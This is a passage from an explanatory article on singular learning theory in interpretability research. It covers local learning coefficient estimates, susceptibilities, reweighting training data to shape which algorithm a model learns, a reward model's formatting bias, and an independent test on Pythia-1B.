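The two induction heads finished training with almost the same LLC. When the researchers measured them again on computer code, one had a significantly higher LLC, so they predicted that it had specialised in patterns common in code. They then ablated each head and looked at the text where the model's predictions worsened most. For that head, the text contained repeated patterns with more punctuation and special characters. I find this more convincing than the clustering because the prediction came from the geometric measurement and a separate test then supported it.

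The study also includes a head whose training history changes how we interpret it. At the end of training, ablating this first-layer head damages the model's ability to close brackets, so someone who saw only the finished model might label it a bracket-matching head. At step 8,500, ablating the same head damaged a different set of sequences. Wang and colleagues concluded that the head had lost some of what it had memorised and begun to supply information to a bracket-matching head in the second layer. They tested this by interfering with what the second-layer head received from the first-layer memorising heads. By the end of training, this hurt predictions when brackets were nested but had little effect when they were not.

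Much of this analysis relied on standard interpretability methods, and the model is tiny. But the researchers noticed the change of role because they were following the heads through training, and they say they could not have clustered the heads confidently from the final LLCs alone.

### How far to trust the estimates

All the language-model results depend on estimating the LLC by sampling with SGLD. Murfet told Filan that he had been "extremely pessimistic" about doing this for models with a hundred million parameters. He now thinks it may be possible, because the LLC could depend on fairly robust features of the posterior that a crude sampler can capture.

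The best evidence comes from deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi's work supplies exact values. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which Murfet co-wrote, compared estimates with those values. Zach Furman and Edmund Lau found good agreement in networks of up to 100 million parameters in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024). But the exact value they used is the lowest LLC among all the perfect solutions, and a given training run may have reached a different solution. In *From Global to Local* (2025), Hitchcock and Hoogland dealt with this by constructing solutions whose LLCs they knew. They compared five samplers and got the best results from a version of SGLD that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

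Nobody can yet explain why this works. The usual convergence guarantees require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two layers the gradient already grows cubically. Earlier theorems show that the basic form of the sampler can diverge on landscapes like this.

For language models there are no exact values to check the estimates against, and Murfet points out that deep linear networks are less degenerate than real networks in some important ways. The estimator also assumes that the model is at a local minimum of the population loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues therefore trust the order of two heads' estimates but not the values. The toy model gives some support for this, because the estimator ranked the most degenerate shapes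 correctly even though it gave them negative values, which a true LLC can't have.

Researchers can find stage boundaries and rank heads using only the shape and order of the curves, but the free energy formula depends on the actual values. If solution B in the earlier example had λ = 5.5 but was estimated at 5, an error of less than 10%, the predicted crossing would be at n = 647 when the true one is near 1,040.

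## Can geometric measurements find circuits and change how they form?

Geometric measurements can find a circuit only if the circuit affects the loss around the trained weights. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) use "structural Bayesianism" for the view that a model's internal structure shapes the posterior through its effect on this loss. Two models that make exactly the same predictions may receive different posterior weight because they compute those predictions differently.

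Murfet and Troiani worked this out for Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a table of rules. A universal machine can run any of them by reading its table from a tape. They suppose that the universal machine sometimes misreads an entry. Every Turing machine then becomes a point in a continuous space of error probabilities, and the loss rises around that point only in directions where the errors change the machine's answers.

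One of Murfet and Troiani's machines checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A, and the space around it has 30 dimensions. On strings of one or two letters, the loss curves upward in only four of them. In 24 others, errors have no effect to second order, and in the last two, the effects of different entries cancel. One of the four corresponds to a mistake about what to do when the machine is in its accepting state and reads an A, which is an obvious way to get a wrong answer. They only hypothesize the same connection for neural networks.

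### From one token to a matrix

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, turned this idea into a measurement called a susceptibility. (Murfet is one of the four authors.) Take the later head of the induction circuit and the token "Okafor" after the second "Marta". Freeze all the weights outside the head, and use SGLD to draw many settings of the head's own weights close to the trained ones. For each setting w, record how far the average loss over all text, L(w), exceeds its value at the trained weights w\*. Also record the gap between the loss on "Okafor", ℓ(w), and the average loss. The susceptibility is the negative covariance of the two:

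χ = −Cov[L(w) − L(w\*), ℓ(w) − L(w)].

Suppose three draws raise the average loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and the gaps are 0.09, 0.28 and 0.47. The covariance is about 0.0013, so χ is about −0.0013. Changes that damage the head's work in general also damage this prediction, which suggests that the head helps to predict "Okafor". A positive value suggests that the head suppresses the token, since damaging the head makes the token more likely. (Baker and colleagues apply this interpretation after subtracting each head's average susceptibility.)

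The term "susceptibility" comes from physics, where it measures, for example, how strongly a material magnetises in a magnetic field. Here, a change in the data plays the role of the magnetic field. A standard identity shows that the covariance equals, up to a constant, the rate at which the posterior average of the first quantity would change if the data contained slightly more of this token. Researchers can therefore predict the response without retraining the model.

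That posterior average is closely related to the head's LLC, so a susceptibility is roughly the rate at which the LLC changes as the data change. Murfet had hoped for a measure of robustness to changing data. Susceptibilities are a step towards that, but they only describe the effect of small changes in the data.

Repeating the measurement for every head and many tokens gives a matrix of components by tokens. This takes only one saved set of weights, so researchers can also apply SLT to a finished model without a saved training history. The main drawback is that each component needs its own sampling run.

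### Recovering the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues computed this matrix for the three-million-parameter language model from the earlier experiments, using 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text. They then applied principal component analysis to each layer's eight heads. This method finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers.

The first pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for every head and mostly separated the starts of words from their ends. The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated all five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven. In the text, it contrasted repeated sequences with word endings. The same division of heads appeared in all four training runs examined. A third pattern partly matched the heads that handle brackets.

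The calculation did not use ablations, but the researchers recognised the induction circuit because earlier ablation studies had mapped it. In an unfamiliar model, they would have had a group of heads and a group of tokens, but no independent way to tell whether a pattern that accounted for 0.4% of the variation mattered.

The tokens tell us more about what heads do than an LLC does. A group of heads that responds to repeated sequences is probably doing something like induction. But the matrix doesn't show how the heads work together, and we still need an intervention to establish that. Susceptibilities also can't replace ablations. Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between a head's susceptibility to a token and the effect of ablating the head on that token. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information.

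### Maps, clusters and known programs

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), by Wang, Baker, Gordon and Murfet, used susceptibilities to draw a map of the same small model. Each token has sixteen susceptibilities, one per head, and the map places tokens with similar values close together. As Wang and Murfet describe it, tokens that follow long runs of spaces formed a protrusion that the researchers called a fin, and the whole shape thickened as the induction circuit developed. Wang and Murfet later trained a model on text without the runs of spaces, and the fin smeared out. When they added long runs of closing curly brackets instead, a new fin grew for brackets. The map depends on the training data, but a fin is a group of tokens, and nobody has shown that a particular circuit produces it.

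In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues, again including Murfet, moved to Pythia-14M, one of a family of open language models released with checkpoints from throughout training. They found 510 interpretable clusters of tokens, including grammatical patterns, code structure and mathematical notation. Half of the clusters matched SAE features. Their method starts from weights and SAEs start from activations, so the agreement is some evidence that both pick up real structure. However, the SAE features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M. The unmatched half could be structure that SAEs miss, a difference between the two models, or clusters that don't mean much.

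Turing machines allow a stricter test because their inner workings are known exactly. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, including Murfet and Troiani, 2026) proves two theorems about them. First, if a machine uses separate intermediate states for the inputs it accepts and those it rejects, certain blocks of its susceptibility matrix have rank at most two, meaning that every row in such a block is a combination of the same two rows. Second, if swapping certain symbols and states leaves the machine unchanged, then swapping the corresponding rows and columns leaves its matrix unchanged.

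They also compared 38,019 small machines that all give the right answers on the same test strings. The rank pattern in the estimated susceptibilities identified exactly the machines with separate paths. This is good evidence for structural Bayesianism in its original setting, because the measurement distinguishes machines that behave identically on the tests. A transformer has no comparable list of rules to check the measurement against.

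### Inverting the matrix

Wang and Murfet's *Patterning* uses the matrix in the other direction, to choose training data that will produce a desired structure. Let μ be the list of posterior averages, one per component, and h the weights on different parts of the data. For small changes,

dμ = χ dh.

To find the data change that produces a chosen dμ, they invert the relation:

dh = χ†dμ.

There are usually far more tokens than components, so many changes to the data would have the same effect. The pseudoinverse, χ†, gives the change with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose one component has susceptibilities of −2, 1 and 0 to three tokens, and we want to lower its average by 1. We could raise the weight of the first token by 0.5, for a sum of squares of 0.25. The pseudoinverse solution raises the first weight by 0.4 and lowers the second by 0.2, for a sum of 0.2.

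They first targeted the induction circuit. They took the tokens that scored most strongly on the induction side of the second pattern and multiplied their loss during training by a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four training runs for each. Induction heads almost never formed at a weight of 0, and they formed earlier than usual at 2 and 4. The unmodified models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Setting the weight to 0 also affected how the heads responded to numbers and to parts of words.

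It is not very surprising that a model fails to learn induction when the text that rewards induction has been removed. A simple filter for repeated sequences might have worked about as well, but the experiment does show that susceptibilities found the relevant tokens.

The second experiment is a harder test. Small transformers had to judge whether sequences of brackets were correctly nested, but the training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could get every training example right by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. Wang and Murfet looked for sequences that affected one solution's LLC much more than the other's, and added more of them to the data, all sequences on which both rules agree. Since a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lower LLC when losses are equal, adding them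 should change which rule the models learn.

They trained 100 models on each dataset and tested them on the sequences that had been left out, where a model that counts fails.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the left-out sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More sequences that are almost nested | 0.004 |
| More sequences with almost equal counts | 0.497 |

As predicted, the almost nested sequences raised the LLC for models that check nesting and hardly changed it for models that count. All 100 new models learned to count. The almost equal sequences were meant to raise the LLC of counting, but the LLC fell for both solutions, and fell further for nesting. Training still shifted toward nesting as intended, though not for the planned reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data may have been too large for an equation that assumes very small changes.

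In this toy task, Wang and Murfet could influence which algorithm a network learned. This result partly provides the explanation that Murfet found missing from circuit diagrams.

### A reward model with nine billion parameters

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a much larger model, a reward model. Reward models score answers, and developers use them to train chatbots to give answers that people prefer. They tend to give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers. The benchmark RM-Bench measures this bias with easy pairs, where the better answer is more elaborate, and hard pairs, where the worse answer is more elaborate.

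The researchers estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the model's loss on the benchmark, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on hard pairs and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on easy pairs. The model became less biased, but its overall accuracy hardly changed (66.9% before and 66.4% after). A finer set of targets raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points and accuracy on hard pairs by 10.2, but lowered the score on a second benchmark by 4.3.

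As a side effect, the first version lowered accuracy by 44.1 points on easy pairs about harmless questions that sound dangerous, where a helpful answer should beat a refusal. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Restoring the normal weight of those pairs cut the drop to 13.3 points and kept the gain on hard pairs. They could find the cause because each weight applies to a particular training example that a person can read.

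The same weights also raised accuracy on hard pairs by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family, but by only 2.8 points in a Llama model.

These results do not show that patterning can build or remove a chosen circuit in a large model, because the targets were benchmark losses, not heads or circuits. The theory also provides less support here than in the smaller experiments. The changes were so large that about 5% of the pairs received negative weights, which the researchers handled by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. Wang and colleagues say the equation gives a direction for the change, but that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding. They also used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success.

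Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours, not counting any retraining. SteerRM, a method that suppresses formatting features found by an SAE, needs no training and raised a different reward model's accuracy on hard pairs by 13.2 points. On this problem, SAEs, which Murfet criticised, did about as well with far less compute.

### An independent test in Pythia-1B

Murfet or his close collaborators ran all these experiments. Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, independently tested the link between geometry and circuits. Other researchers had already made SLT estimates for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but they had no separately established circuit to compare the estimates with.

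Ji and colleagues studied how Pythia-1B predicts the next closing bracket in a nested sequence. Using interventions alone, they identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLPs. When they removed the part of the circuit's signals that encodes which brackets are still open, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random parts of the same size made little difference.

They then measured every component at all 154 public checkpoints. Their main measure, the Fisher trace, summarises in one number how sharply the loss curves around a component's weights. If geometry follows mechanism, the trace should change when the effect of ablating the component changes. The median partial rank correlation between these two changes from one checkpoint to the next was 0.51, after controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The correlation was positive for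 97% of components.

Most of this correlation came from a trend shared across the model. When they replaced each component's own ablation history with the median history of all components, the correlation was still 0.50. It was also nearly as high outside the circuit (0.49) as inside it (0.56). A change in the Fisher trace is therefore weak evidence about which component is taking on a new role.

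Another measure, closer to the LLC, counts roughly how many directions in a component's weights the data constrain. This count was more specific to each component, but within the circuit its changes barely followed changes in causal effect (0.09, against 0.47 elsewhere). Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components became more important along directions that were already constrained. By definition, the LLC doesn't detect this kind of change either, since λ is ½ whether the loss is x² or 100x².

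A component's causal effect correlated most strongly (0.97) with the curvature of the loss as one scales the component's output up or down. But scaling an output down slightly is already a small ablation, so one would expect close agreement.

Ji and colleagues' results also raise doubts about SGLD at this scale. Under standard settings, it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they kept the samples close enough to the trained weights to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected almost nothing except the artificial pull towards those weights. They therefore drew their own samples from a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same. Inside that region, the leading term beyond curvature typically changed the estimate by about 0.03%, so SLT added almost nothing to the ordinary Fisher information.

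This need not hold for every singular model. Snikkers and colleagues constructed a small example in which susceptibilities detect structure that does not appear at all in the second derivatives of the loss. In Pythia-1B, the SGLD estimates that went outside the region tracked the formation of one internal variable, the distance back to the last unclosed bracket, while none of the local measures did. Those estimates may be useful, but they are hard to describe as measurements of the geometry near the trained weights.

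Ji and colleagues did not test susceptibilities, but susceptibilities also depend on SGLD. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the usual guarantees for SGLD probably don't apply to their nine-billion-parameter model either.
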